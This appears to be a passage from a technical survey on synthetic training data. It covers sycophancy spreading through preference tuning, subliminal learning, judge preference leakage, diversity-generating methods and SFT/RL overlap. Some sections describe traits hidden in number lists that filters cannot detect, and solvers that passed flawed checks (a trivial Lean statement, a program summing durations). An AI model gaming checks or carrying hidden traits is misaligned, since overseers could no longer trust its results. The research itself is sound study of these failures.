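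Larger models are often more sycophantic, so some of this correlation could come from differences in general ability. But ability probably doesn't explain all of it, because preferring the larger model in the OLMo 2 pair did not raise the rate. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad answers also produced rates above 32%, while SFT on the preferred answers produced 21.3%. Tülu 3 8B's rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% with its original GPT-judged preference data, but rose to 27.0% when the team used preference data from the two Qwen models instead.

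Preference tuning made Olmo 3 give in more often when the user objected without offering another answer. The rate did not rise in six further tests where the user named a specific wrong answer. In those tests, the model already switched 97.5% of the time after SFT, compared with 96.7% after preference tuning.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning passes on a trait through data that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues largely repeated their procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and used a program to discard every answer that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal, and asked it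 about its favorite animal in 50 different ways.

When the animal was the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a separate replication, used a control to rule out the fine-tuning procedure itself as the source of the preference. It also found that random numbers and gibberish transmitted the preference better than medical text did, so varied data may carry a hidden trait more effectively than narrow data.

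The teacher and student must start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes this to how a preference changes the numbers the teacher writes. A preference for wolves slightly shifts the probabilities of certain digits, in a pattern that depends on the teacher's exact weights. A student with the same starting weights can match the pattern through a similar internal change, which also makes it favor wolves. In a different model, the same digits have no link to wolves. This explanation fits earlier experiments, in which shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect.

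Developers meet this condition whenever they train a model on its own output or on the output of another model with the same base. Sycophancy spread even between models with different bases, from Qwen teachers to students built on Olmo 3 and Llama. Its signal probably lies in text features that different models share.

How much subliminal learning matters in practice is still in dispute. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

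W = W₀ + c·BA

Here c is a constant, and the rank of BA limits how complex the change can be. The 50.4% result was at rank 32. At rank 512 the rate was 10.3%, close to where it started. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights directly. It depended on the prompt as well. The student had trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, and when the researchers removed it before the test, only 12.9% of answers mentioned wolves.

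Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that it is typically absent when all the weights are free to change. But they also produced it without LoRA, by penalizing large changes to the model, and found that more training data strengthened it. It therefore seems that any restriction on how much the student model can change, such as LoRA, can cause the effect.

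Ordinary text can also carry a trait. Nief and colleagues found no effect with numbers in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher model passed its preference for tigers to Llama 3.1 8B by paraphrasing a standard set of instructions and answers. Paraphrasing is much closer than generating numbers to how developers make synthetic data, but the result is harder to interpret because a paraphrase can contain faint hints of a preference that a filter misses.

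### Preference leakage

Developers often have a language model judge their student's answers. If the judge is also the generator, or a related model, the student's score may be too high. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. To measure it, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained a separate student on each set of answers, and then had all three generators judge the students against one another.

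The leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own generator is the judge with its average win rate under both generators in a pair. If GPT-4o prefers its own student 60% of the time and Gemini prefers that student 40% of the time, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 10 points above it, an excess of 20%. The score is the average of this excess over both students. With Mistral 7B as the student model, it was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Two judges with the same preferences would also produce a score near zero, so the last result does not prove that GPT-4o and Llama were fair.

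Leakage weakens as the judge and the generator become less closely related. The leakage score was 19% to 22% when the generator was a model trained on the judge's output. It was 8.9% when the two were different models from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and 2.8% for older members of the same families. Leakage also grew with the share of synthetic data in the training mix, with no safe threshold. It was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on more subjective tasks such as writing.

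The judges favored their own students' answers even though they did no better than chance when asked to identify them. But a small classifier told the three students' answers apart with 82.4% accuracy, so each student had picked up recognizable features of its generator. Style and format seem to be the most important of these. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

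Preference leakage can hide narrowing. As a student's output loses unusual phrasings and becomes more like its generator's, a related judge may score it higher even though its range has shrunk. A judge that sees only one answer per question also cannot detect that the student writes much the same thing every time. Li and colleagues did not measure diversity, so the size of this effect is unknown. A developer can reduce the risk by using human raters or a judge from an unrelated model family, and by measuring diversity separately.

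### What filtering can and cannot remove

Filtering works best on biases that a program can count. It can discard surplus articles about North America but cannot supply missing ones about Africa. Only 0.12% of the people GPT-4o generated were conservatives, and at that rate a developer would have to generate more than 80,000 people to find 100 conservatives. Requesting the missing items directly, as Yu and colleagues did with locations, takes far less generation.

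Biased treatment within the text is harder to remove. In their experiments on bias inheritance, Li and colleagues tried adding a warning that the text might be biased, hiding words that name a group, and penalizing differences between the average embeddings of real and synthetic text. Each method helped on some tasks but not others. Hiding group names helped most when only 5% of the data was synthetic, and it did less against implicit bias, which remains when the names are hidden.

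Preference leakage is a fault in the evaluation, so developers can also correct for it there. Measured against human judgements, GPT-4 wrongly favored models trained on its family's output 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favored their rivals. Asking it to be fair did not help. Neither did paraphrasing the answers, despite the earlier result with neutral rewriting. Adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

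A content filter cannot detect the bias in subliminal data, because the lists contain only numbers. Using a generator whose starting model differs from the student's avoids the known mechanism.

Blank and colleagues tried a more sophisticated filter to reduce sycophancy. They calculated how preference tuning had changed Olmo 3's internal activity on the test questions, then removed the training pairs that pushed the model most strongly in the same direction. Removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although in earlier work removing 30,000 pairs this way had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%.

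The signal appears to be spread thinly over the whole data set. Training on a random 10,000 of the Qwen pairs raised the sycophancy rate only to 14.3%, but training on 75,000 raised it to 31.1%, almost as high as with the full Olmo 3 set. The student's ability to tell preferred answers from rejected ones grew similarly with the amount of data, so removing enough pairs to prevent sycophancy would also remove much of the intended training. Blank and colleagues instead recommend choosing teachers with similar sycophancy rates, or drawing answers from a large pool of models. The first option requires testing the teachers for sycophancy before they write any data, and developers would need to do the same for any other trait they want to keep out.

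## Does more varied synthetic data produce a better model, and how is it made?

More varied synthetic data usually produces a better student model, as long as the added variety covers something the student needs and the answers are correct. It helps most when narrower data would miss part of the task, or when the student gets many attempts at unfamiliar problems. Variety that strays from the task can make the student worse. Most methods add variety by changing what goes into the generator's prompt, so that the generator's habits no longer determine the subject of each problem.

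### Changing the number of seeds

Wang and colleagues, who devised the coverage score, ran one of the cleanest tests. They kept the training set about the same size and changed only the number of human-written problems it was based on. They used between 0.1% and 10% of GSM8K's roughly 7,400 training problems as seeds and had GPT-4.1 write variations on each. The narrowest set had 999 variations on each of about seven problems, and the broadest had nine on each of about 740. GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions, and the team fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama 3.2 1B on each set.

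Accuracy on the GSM8K test rose with the number of seeds. Across the seven sets, the correlation between accuracy and the coverage score was 0.97. Accuracy was not significantly correlated with how closely the individual problems resembled the reference problems.

The 0.97 doesn't settle whether coverage itself helps the student, because adding seeds raises the coverage score and could also help in other ways. For example, each set included its own seeds, so the broader sets contained more human-written problems. The seeds also came from the same collection as the test. The experiment shows that writing many variations on a few problems is a poor substitute for adding seeds, but not that every kind of variety would help.

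Another set, containing one variation on every GSM8K training problem, produced a better student model than the original human-written problems. Since the two sets cover much the same material, the improvement may come more from GPT-5.2's solutions than from the problems.

### Topics in pre-training

In 2024, Chen and colleagues, who devised the clustering score, found a similar pattern in pre-training. They trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 34 billion tokens of human text plus synthetic passages from GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote 10, 20 or 30 passages on each of 100,000 or 300,000 topics. The researchers weighted the synthetic text so that it always counted as 4.5 billion tokens.

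More topics generally led to higher average accuracy on eight tests of common sense and general knowledge. More passages per topic raised accuracy at first, then made no difference or lowered it. But the sets with fewer topics also contained less text, so the models were trained on each passage more often, which may explain part of the difference. The smallest set had 0.58 billion tokens, and the model was trained on it almost eight times over.

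The benefit of variety was larger after the team fine-tuned all the models on the same instructions. As variety increased, the smaller model's scores after pre-training leveled off, but its scores after fine-tuning kept rising. A developer who tests only the base model could therefore underestimate the value of varied pre-training data. These are very small models by current standards, and the team measured variety with its own score, which often conflicted with older measures.

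### Difficulty and diversity

*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of difficulty and variety. Gemma 2 27B wrote new problems with answers, starting from the MATH training problems. The student, a Gemma 2 9B model already fine-tuned on MATH, tried each new problem 16 times. Its solve rate was the share of attempts that reached the generator's answer, and a lower rate meant a harder problem. The team discarded problems with solve rates below 10% or above 90%. Four versions of the method each wrote about 320,000 problems, so the study's headline figure of 20 million problem-solution pairs counts all 16 attempts at each problem.

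The researchers chose training sets of equal size, between about 4,000 and 33,000 problems, from one version's output. They chose some at random and others for difficulty, for the number of different skills, or for both.

Harder problems helped on the MATH test, which resembles the seeds. At the largest size, a set with an average solve rate of 20% beat one with an average of 80% by more than 2.5 points. Choosing problems for variety alone did no better on MATH than choosing at random. Variety mattered more on the AIME competition, which is harder and less like the seeds. The student trained on varied problems solved 25% of the AIME problems within 96 attempts, compared with 19% for the student trained on a random set. The advantage became clear only at 16 or more attempts. An AIME paper has 15 problems, so a six-point gap may amount to very few problems.

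The sets chosen for both difficulty and variety did best on both tests at nearly every size. With about 33,000 of these examples, the student scored 45.5% on MATH, close to the 47% it scored with 500,000 less selectively chosen examples.

### When variety does not help

*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models fine-tuned on synthetic data always did worse than those fine-tuned on human data, even when the synthetic data was more varied. The team generated seven datasets of increasing variety for each of two tasks: answering questions about long stories and completing five-sentence stories. They fine-tuned three models, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured each model's loss on human-written test data, where a lower loss means better prediction.

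In the main experiments, more variety lowered the loss for both tasks. The synthetic questions were less varied than the human ones, which could explain why they were worse for training. But some of the synthetic stories had more variety than the human ones, measured by the number of distinct five-word phrases, and still produced worse student models.

The likely reason is that the synthetic stories were a different kind of text from the human ones. The distance between them, measured as KL divergence, was 2.45 for the least varied set and 3.02 for the most varied. For the questions, it never exceeded about 0.011. The story prompts used topics that a language model had invented, so adding topics made the stories more varied but no more like the human ones.

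The results of all four studies make sense if what matters is how well the data covers the task. Each extra GSM8K seed adds a kind of problem that may appear on the test. A random sample of MATH variations already covers MATH well, so selecting for variety fills part of a fixed budget with unusual combinations of skills, some of which are useful on AIME. Invented story topics add variety that does not improve test scores.

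The two studies scored their students differently, which probably also helps explain why synthetic data beat human data in one and lost in the other. GSM8K checks only the final number, so writing like GPT-5.2 doesn't lower a student's score. Loss on human stories depends on every word, so a student that writes good stories in a model's style still scores badly.

Zhu and colleagues also tested mixtures of human and synthetic data. Replacing just 10% of a human data set with synthetic examples raised the loss. When there were only about 2,200 human question-answer pairs, adding synthetic ones helped. However, the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again once about 80% of the data was synthetic. Adding synthetic stories to 2,000 human ones gradually made the student models worse. Synthetic data therefore seems most useful when human examples are scarce and the generator can imitate them closely.

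### Seeding with topics and readers

The simplest way to add variety is to put a different seed in each prompt. A program draws the seed from a long list, so a generator that tends to write shopping problems has to write about bridges or bacteria when one of those is the seed.

Chen and colleagues built their list by collecting Wikipedia pages and having GPT-4 extract a hierarchy of topics and keywords from each. After removing duplicates, they had 620,000 topics. In each prompt, they gave GPT-4o a topic with its keywords and asked for a textbook passage ending in a question and a worked answer.

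They then varied the style, asking for blog posts and how-to guides as well as textbook prose. They also added personas, which are short descriptions of intended readers. A program drew several personas at random, and GPT-4o chose the most suitable. Both changes increased variety and the student's accuracy. But variety fell when the team supplied several topics and let GPT-4o choose which to combine, possibly because it kept choosing similar combinations.

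Even the data from the plain topic prompt, at 10.4 billion tokens, trained models about as well as the 22.1 billion tokens in the first version of Cosmopedia, an open collection of synthetic textbooks. But a weaker generator wrote most of Cosmopedia, so the seeds may not fully explain this result. In a separate test, stronger generators wrote more varied text, and models trained on that text performed better. Mixing text from several generators helped slightly.

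Once the topics have been extracted, seeding takes one request to the generator per passage, but it does not check the answers. In the GSM8K experiment, Wang and colleagues made a second request for each solution and had GPT-5.4 repair any problem whose answer was not a positive whole number. This rule catches errors such as a bill split into fractions of a cent, but it misses any wrong answer that is a positive whole number.

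### Filling a tree or grid

A seed list can still have gaps and crowded areas. A more systematic method divides the subject into cells, using a tree or a grid, and fills each one. In a tree, the subject branches into topics and each topic into narrower ones. Ten branches at each of four levels would give 10,000 narrow topics. In a grid, each cell is a combination of properties, such as a geometry problem with two steps and a sports setting. A program finds the emptiest cells and requests problems for them, much as CoverSynth did with question types.

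One version of Havrilla and colleagues' method works this way, with cells defined by skills:

1. A model labels each problem with up to three skills from a list of the 100 most common in MATH.
2. A program picks a combination of skills at random, then a problem that uses it.
3. The generator writes a variation on that problem.
4. The student tries the variation 16 times, and the program stores it under its own combination of skills.
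5. When a cell is full, the program removes the easiest problems.

There are 166,750 possible combinations, most of which would make strange problems. After writing 100,000 problems, this version found about 5,000 new combinations. A simpler version, which only wrote variations on randomly chosen MATH problems, found 4,250. The gap widened after the team removed problems that were too easy or too hard, leaving about 3,000 combinations compared with 2,000.

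Yet the simpler version trained the better student, which scored 47% on MATH, compared with 44% for the other student, and also did better on AIME. Invalid problems seem to be the main reason. If the generator's answer is wrong, the student seldom reaches it, so the problem looks hard and the program keeps it as a seed for more. When Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the problems independently, its answers disagreed with the generator's more often on harder problems. The simpler version avoided building on these errors because it always returned to the original MATH problems. It also produced more usable problems from the same number of requests.

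The same study found that choosing difficult and varied problems from a finished collection helped. It therefore seems safer to generate a wide range of problems and then select from them than to build each round on the hardest results of the previous one, at least when nobody has checked the answers.

This method takes a lot of compute because of the repeated attempts. On average, each version used about five million attempts to get 80,000 usable problems, or 64 attempts per problem. About three-quarters of the generated problems were lost, mostly because the student never reached the given answer. The solve rate cannot be used to separate the wrong problems from those that were too hard. A larger generator also helped. The smallest one tested raised the student's MATH score by 5 points, and the two larger ones added another 2.5 and 1.5.

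### Evolving an archive during training

The methods above prepare a data set before training starts. As the student improves, many of the problems become too easy to teach it anything. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, keep changing the problems during reinforcement learning. Their archive is a grid in which each cell holds problems from one setting, such as professional life or science. The process repeats these steps:

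1. A program picks a good problem from the archive and a setting whose current problems are weak.
2. The model being trained rewrites the problem to fit that setting.
3. The program discards the new version if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The model tries the new problem several times, and the program calculates its learnability.
5. The new problem replaces the one in its cell if its learnability is higher.

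Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model solves the problem. It is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 when it always or never succeeds. This measure suits GRPO, which gets no training signal when all the answers to a problem score the same. Stored scores also decay over time, so problems that have become easy are replaced.

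The model can change a problem in three ways. In one example, a fog bank covers 9 miles in 256 minutes, and the problem is to find how long it takes to cover 72 miles (2,048 minutes). The model can change the setting, here to a laboratory experiment with the same numbers. It can add a distractor, such as a sentence about fog creeping over the rooftops. It can also make a symbolic change, which alters the mathematics, so the fog now starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slows "uniformly" to half that speed by the far side. The model's answer is 384 minutes, which is right if the speed falls steadily over time, but if it falls steadily with distance, the answer is about 399. A model can easily introduce small ambiguities like this when it writes both the problem and its answer.

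The team trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, starting from templates for school word problems. The table shows accuracy on the same kind of problem, on versions with one or two extra conditions, on a sample of 500 MATH problems, and on unusual problems written by GPT-5.

| Training | School problems | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | MATH sample | Unusual problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
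| None | 88.0% | 77.4% | 62.6% | 68.0% | 86.6% |
| Random templates | 85.4% | 63.4% | 51.6% | 62.6% | 81.6% |
| Archive, templates only | 87.6% | 64.2% | 46.4% | 63.2% | 79.6% |
| Archive, new settings | 94.1% | 84.1% | 64.4% | 67.4% | 86.6% |
| Archive, all three changes | 94.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% | 69.6% | 89.0% |

The archive alone did not help, so the gain must come from the rewritten problems. The size of the gain depends on the comparison. Training on the original templates made the model much worse on harder problems, perhaps because they were too simple for a model that had already been carefully trained. Compared with the model before this further training, training on the archive with all three changes raised scores by about 6 points on each of the first two tests and 3 on the next. The differences on the last two tests are within the margin of error. A comparison with a good set of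 human-written competition problems would be more demanding.

Many of the rewritten problems were invalid. GPT-5 mini judged 22% invalid when the untrained model changed only the setting, and 44% when it made all three kinds of change. After training, both figures were about 36%. At first, the more learnable problems were less often invalid, so learnability worked as a filter. After training, the more learnable problems were more often invalid. Röpke and colleagues suggest that a stronger model solves most valid problems easily, so flawed ones make up more of those it solves only sometimes. Training rewards the model only for solving problems, whereas some forms of self-play also reward it for writing good ones.

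The extra work raised average use of the processors that run the model from 3% to 52%. Much of that capacity would otherwise have been idle, but training was still consistently slower.

### Writing programs that generate and check problems

A generator can write a program that checks answers instead of supplying the answers itself. Checking a completed sudoku grid, for example, is much faster than solving the puzzle. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) used this idea to make "environments", each of which can produce unlimited problems of one type. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout.

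1. The model suggests keywords after reading sample problems from two reasoning benchmarks, and the researchers add some of their own from computer science, for a total of about 100.
2. For each keyword, the model writes eight environments in Python. Each has one function that creates random cases at a chosen difficulty, one that turns a case into a question, and one that checks an answer.
3. The model reviews the code and sample questions. It looks for checkers that don't depend on a stored answer, or for tasks that are easy for a program but hard to do by hand. It gets one chance to revise a failed environment.
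4. The program generates problems at five levels of difficulty, and the model tries to solve them.
5. The team keeps an environment only if the solve rate falls significantly as the difficulty rises.

In one environment, the task is to find the path through a grid of numbers with the lowest total, moving only right or down. In a sample grid with the rows 2 7 3 1, 5 1 8 4, 3 6 2 9 and 1 4 7 2, the best path goes down the left side and along the bottom, for a total of 24. The checker computes the answer with a standard algorithm, so it does not rely on a language model's reasoning.

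The team kept 418 of about 800 environments and used them to generate 16,000 training problems. Reinforcement learning on these raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 65.9% to 75.2% on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 11.2% to 14.3% on a harder successor. Some of the keywords came from Big-Bench Hard itself, so that gain may partly reflect practice on related tasks. Accuracy also rose from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 9.8% to 14.0% on AIME 2024, although the training included no mathematics data from people.

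He and colleagues ran two further tests to find the source of the improvement. When they held the total number of problems steady, more environments produced a better model, which is direct evidence that variety helps. Training on model-written answers, without code or checkers, improved the Big-Bench Hard score by only 4% in relative terms, compared with 14% for the full method. The lead over SynLogic, an earlier set of handmade environments, is less certain. SynLogic's score of 66.5% on Big-Bench Hard came from its original developers, whose scoring had undercounted correct answers from the Qwen model.

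Most of the effort comes at the start. Almost half of the environments failed, but each surviving one can generate new problems without further requests to a model. A faulty checker gives wrong rewards on every problem from its environment. The checkers seldom crashed after filtering, but a checker that runs without crashing can still accept a wrong answer. The method is also limited to tasks that a short program can check, which excludes most writing and much of science.

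### Filling templates from real queries

Real questions from users are another source of variety. For *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) collected about 21.5 million queries from chatbot logs, search engines, forums and existing instruction sets. They removed harmful queries and any that overlapped with common tests, then turned about 18 million into templates by replacing specific details with descriptions of what belongs there. For example, "How do I remove red wine from a wool carpet?" could become a template with slots for a stain and a material.

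They then combined the templates with web documents. An embedding model found templates that fit a whole document or one of five parts of it, so that questions did not all come from the opening. A program sampled the matches so that simple and complex templates appeared about as often as they do in real queries. Another model used the document to fill in each template's slots and answer the resulting question, with at least 80% of each answer quoted directly. A judge model scored each question-answer pair from 1 to 5, and the team kept those scoring 4 or 5.

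People therefore supply variety through both the questions and the documents. Quoting the documents should also limit factual errors to those already in them, although a question can still poorly match the quoted passage.

To reduce the computation needed at this scale, the team used Llama 3.3 70B to produce examples of each step, then trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on those examples to do most of the work. The answering model also wrote only the first and last words of each quotation, and a program copied the rest from the document. The team produced more than a billion question-answer pairs this way.

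Models trained from scratch on these pairs did better on three tests of how well they answer requests than models trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents or from earlier kinds of rewriting. Part of this advantage probably comes from format, because the tests and the training data both consist of requests.

### Real and synthetic problems in RL for code

Programming contests provide tens of thousands of human-written problems with tests, so reinforcement learning for code is a good place to compare human and synthetic problems. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3 8B on 25,000 and 81,000 human problems in separate runs. Performance leveled off early in both, and the larger set brought little benefit. The entropy of the model's answers fell at the same time, leaving it fewer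 new approaches to discover.

To make synthetic problems, the team gave the generator, GPT-OSS-120B, a piece of code as a seed. Some seeds were correct solutions to human contest problems, and others were 25 to 50 consecutive lines from random open-source files. The generator wrote a function, some inputs and a description, and running the function produced the correct outputs. The same model, set to reason less, then tried 32 times to reproduce the function. The generator received the pass rate and some sample attempts, and used them to adjust the problem. The team repeated this for six turns per seed.

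In one example, the seed was a short solution to a puzzle about dice. The generator's first problem was to count the ways to reach a total with dice showing 2 to 6, which the solver answered correctly in 87.5% of attempts. The generator then limited the number of dice, and the pass rate fell to 25%.

Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 human ones improved results on LiveCodeBench for all three models tested: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B. The total amount of training stayed the same, so the models saw each problem less often. For Qwen3 8B, training on the mixed set also gave better results than training on the 81,000 human problems on every part of the benchmark except the medium-difficulty problems. This suggests that the plateau was at least partly due to the data. Scores on mathematics tests rose for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, but stayed level or fell slightly for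 Qwen3 8B.

Sancaktar and colleagues found that random code was a slightly better seed than contest solutions when the synthetic problems supplemented human ones. It raised both pass@1 and pass@10 on LiveCodeBench, probably because variations on contest problems mostly repeat what the human set already covers. When they trained only on synthetic problems, the choice of seed made almost no difference, though contest seeds led to slightly faster improvement. They matched the two synthetic sets for difficulty, so easier problems cannot explain either result. But they repeated each comparison only two or three times, and the differences were small.

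Training on synthetic problems alone matched the overall LiveCodeBench score from training on human-written problems, but the gains came mainly on easy problems, and results on medium ones declined. The team had kept every problem with a pass rate from 1% to 97%, which left mostly easy problems.

Varying the type of task was more useful. The team compared 20,000 problems of one type, writing a function from examples, with a mix of 5,000 problems from each of four types: that one, predicting a function's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and finding an input that makes a test fail. The mix led to better scores on mathematics tests and a higher pass@10 on LiveCodeBench, but a slightly lower pass@1.

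The six-turn process takes up to 192 solution attempts per seed, but it produced about four times as many usable problems as the same number of separate requests, because the generator could correct formatting errors and problems that were too hard. Running the code guarantees that the stored outputs match the function, but a problem can still be flawed. In one case, a complicated scheduling problem lost its description, and the solver passed every test with a program that only added up the durations and compared the total with the time limit.

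## Why keep fine-tuning problems apart from reinforcement-learning problems?

Reinforcement learning (RL) works by comparing a model's better and worse attempts at the same problem. If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has already taught the model the answer, nearly all the attempts succeed and there is little to compare. Several developers therefore remove SFT problems from their RL data. In a controlled experiment from April 2026, RL on new problems raised accuracy by 9 to 10 percentage points, while RL on the SFT problems barely changed it. The experiment covered only one model and one task. Some developers also have sensible reasons for using the same problems for both SFT and RL.

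### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

GRPO turns the rewards for a group of rollouts, often eight per problem, into an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token of a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage causes a larger change, but the method limits how far one update can move the model.

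Suppose a model tries the museum ticket problem eight times and gets the right answer, 42, twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct rollout gets only +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

If all eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 1 and every reward equals it, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens if all eight are wrong. In both cases the model learns nothing from the comparison, although generating the answers took as much computation as usual.

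SFT doesn't have this limitation, because it needs only one good answer to imitate. But it can't use a model's own wrong answers to make those mistakes less likely, as RL does. Lambert calls this a huge difference between the methods in *Q&A 3*, part of a course on post-training.

Groups with no signal are common even when nobody has reused a problem. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) counted them over the first 200 training steps of three Qwen3 base models. For the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), 61% of groups had only wrong answers and 5% had only correct ones, so only 34% had a signal. The larger models had a signal in 44% to 49% of groups, and more of their groups without one had only correct answers.

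The share of problems for which every rollout is correct also grows as a model improves during training, as *DAPO* (2025) reports of its own RL system. To compensate, DAPO samples extra problems and discards every group whose rollouts all score the same. This keeps each batch full of useful comparisons, but *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that generating the discarded answers still uses compute.

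### What fine-tuning does to a problem

With enough repetition, SFT makes a model write the given answer, or something close to it, on almost every attempt.

Suppose a model solves a problem 25% of the time before SFT. Eight rollouts then have about a 10% chance of all getting the same score, nearly always because all are wrong. If SFT on that problem raises the success rate to 95%, that chance rises to 66%, now because all are correct. At a success rate of 99%, it is 92%.

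A problem that the model has just solved eight times out of eight can still be useful, because the next eight attempts may include a mistake. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran RL on only such problems, about 4,300 from MATH. Average scores on eight tests rose by 0.8 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 3.0 points for Qwen3 4B. The gains were uneven, and the 4B model's score on the 2025 AIME competition rose from 13.1% to 27.4%.

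The team also tried fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions to this easy data before RL. RL then added only 0.1 points for the smaller of the two trained models and 2.0 for the larger, and both finished below the versions that had skipped fine-tuning. This fits the idea that fine-tuning first reduces how much a model can gain from RL. The differences are small, though, and the problems were already easy for the models before fine-tuning.

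### The overlap experiment

Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026) tested this question directly in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*. They trained Qwen3-8B to translate mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean 4, a language in which a program can check proofs. The model wrote only the statement, with a placeholder for the proof. When a problem asked for a value, the team usually added the answer to the prompt so that the model only had to translate the problem, not solve it.

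They first fine-tuned the model on 20,000 pairs of statements and translations from four public collections, going through the data twice. They then ran GRPO three times from this same starting point, each time with about 16,000 prompts from the same four collections:

- **0% overlap:** none of the prompts had appeared in the SFT data.
- **30% overlap:** about 4,800 prompts came from the SFT data and 11,200 were new.
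- **100% overlap:** every prompt came from the SFT data.

The model wrote eight translations of each statement. A translation that Lean rejected scored 0. Another language model, Gemini Flash 3, compared each accepted translation with a reference translation and scored it from 0 to 1.

The second check is necessary because Lean accepts any well-formed statement, even one with the wrong meaning. One test problem asks how many regions n great circles make on a sphere, where the answer is n² − n + 2. A model translated this into the bare statement that n² − n + 2 equals itself. Lean accepted it, and Gemini scored it 0.

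The team tested every version on Gaokao-Formal, 495 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, and PutnamBench, 672 harder problems from an American university competition. In the table, "accepted" is the share of single attempts that Lean accepted. "Accurate" is the share that also scored at least 0.7 for meaning, which the paper calls semantic accuracy.

| Training | Gaokao: accepted | Gaokao: accurate | Putnam: accepted | Putnam: accurate |
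|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 10.2% | 11.3% | 3.3% |
| SFT only | 61.8% | 41.0% | 28.5% | 14.3% |
| RL only | 50.9% | 28.1% | 36.1% | 11.9% |
| SFT, then RL with 0% overlap | 77.6% | 51.4% | 47.9% | 23.6% |
| SFT, then RL with 30% overlap | 76.4% | 48.6% | 46.4% | 22.9% |
| SFT, then RL with 100% overlap | 62.9% | 40.6% | 29.1% | 14.7% |

RL raised semantic accuracy by 10.4 points on Gaokao-Formal and 9.3 on PutnamBench when it used problems that were new to the model, but changed accuracy by less than half a point on either test when it used only problems from fine-tuning.

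In the 30% run, 70% of the prompts were new, and the model kept 73% of the gain on Gaokao-Formal and 92% on PutnamBench. This is roughly what one would expect if the old prompts neither helped nor hurt. A developer who finds a small overlap after training has therefore probably wasted some computing power but not damaged the model.

Using new problems for RL also helped when the model had several attempts, at least on the harder test. On PutnamBench, pass@8 for accurate translations was 34.2% after SFT, 43.0% after RL with no overlap and 34.8% after RL with full overlap. On Gaokao-Formal, the figures were 70.9%, 72.7% and 69.9%, so RL there mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already translate sometimes.

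### How far the result can be trusted

Su and colleagues suggest that rewards on the old problems were already near their maximum, which left little for RL to improve. The run with 30% overlap had the highest average reward during training but did worse on the tests than the run with no overlap, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have picked the wrong model. Runs with more overlap also had lower entropy throughout, which suggests that the model was repeating memorized answers.

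The training reward is weaker evidence for this explanation than it first appears, because if familiar problems inflate the reward, the run with 100% overlap should have had the highest reward, and it didn't. The team's settings list reward normalization as disabled, so this run may not have used the standard GRPO formula. If the program skipped only the division by the standard deviation, groups with nearly equal scores would produce very small updates, which fits the explanation. If it also skipped subtracting the mean, RL would fail in a different way, because an all-correct group would make the memorized answers even more likely.

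The number of different problems could also explain the result, as the team acknowledges. Across both stages, the model trained on about 36,000 different problems with no overlap, 31,200 with 30% overlap and 20,000 with full overlap. The added variety could have improved the model even if rewards never came near their maximum. Comparing runs that use the same total number of different problems but divide them differently between SFT and RL could separate the two explanations. Either explanation gives a developer with a fixed collection of problems a reason to split it between the two stages.

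The experiment has other limits. The team trained each version only once, so the 0.7-point difference between the 0% and 30% runs on PutnamBench could easily be chance. They turned off the model's reasoning mode, while most current RL trains models that reason at length. The same AI judge supplied the training reward and the test scores, and nobody compared its scores with human judgements. The three sets of RL prompts came from the same sources, but the team didn't check that they were equally difficult. These limits are unlikely to explain the full gap of about 10 points between no overlap and full overlap, but the gap may be very different for other models and tasks.

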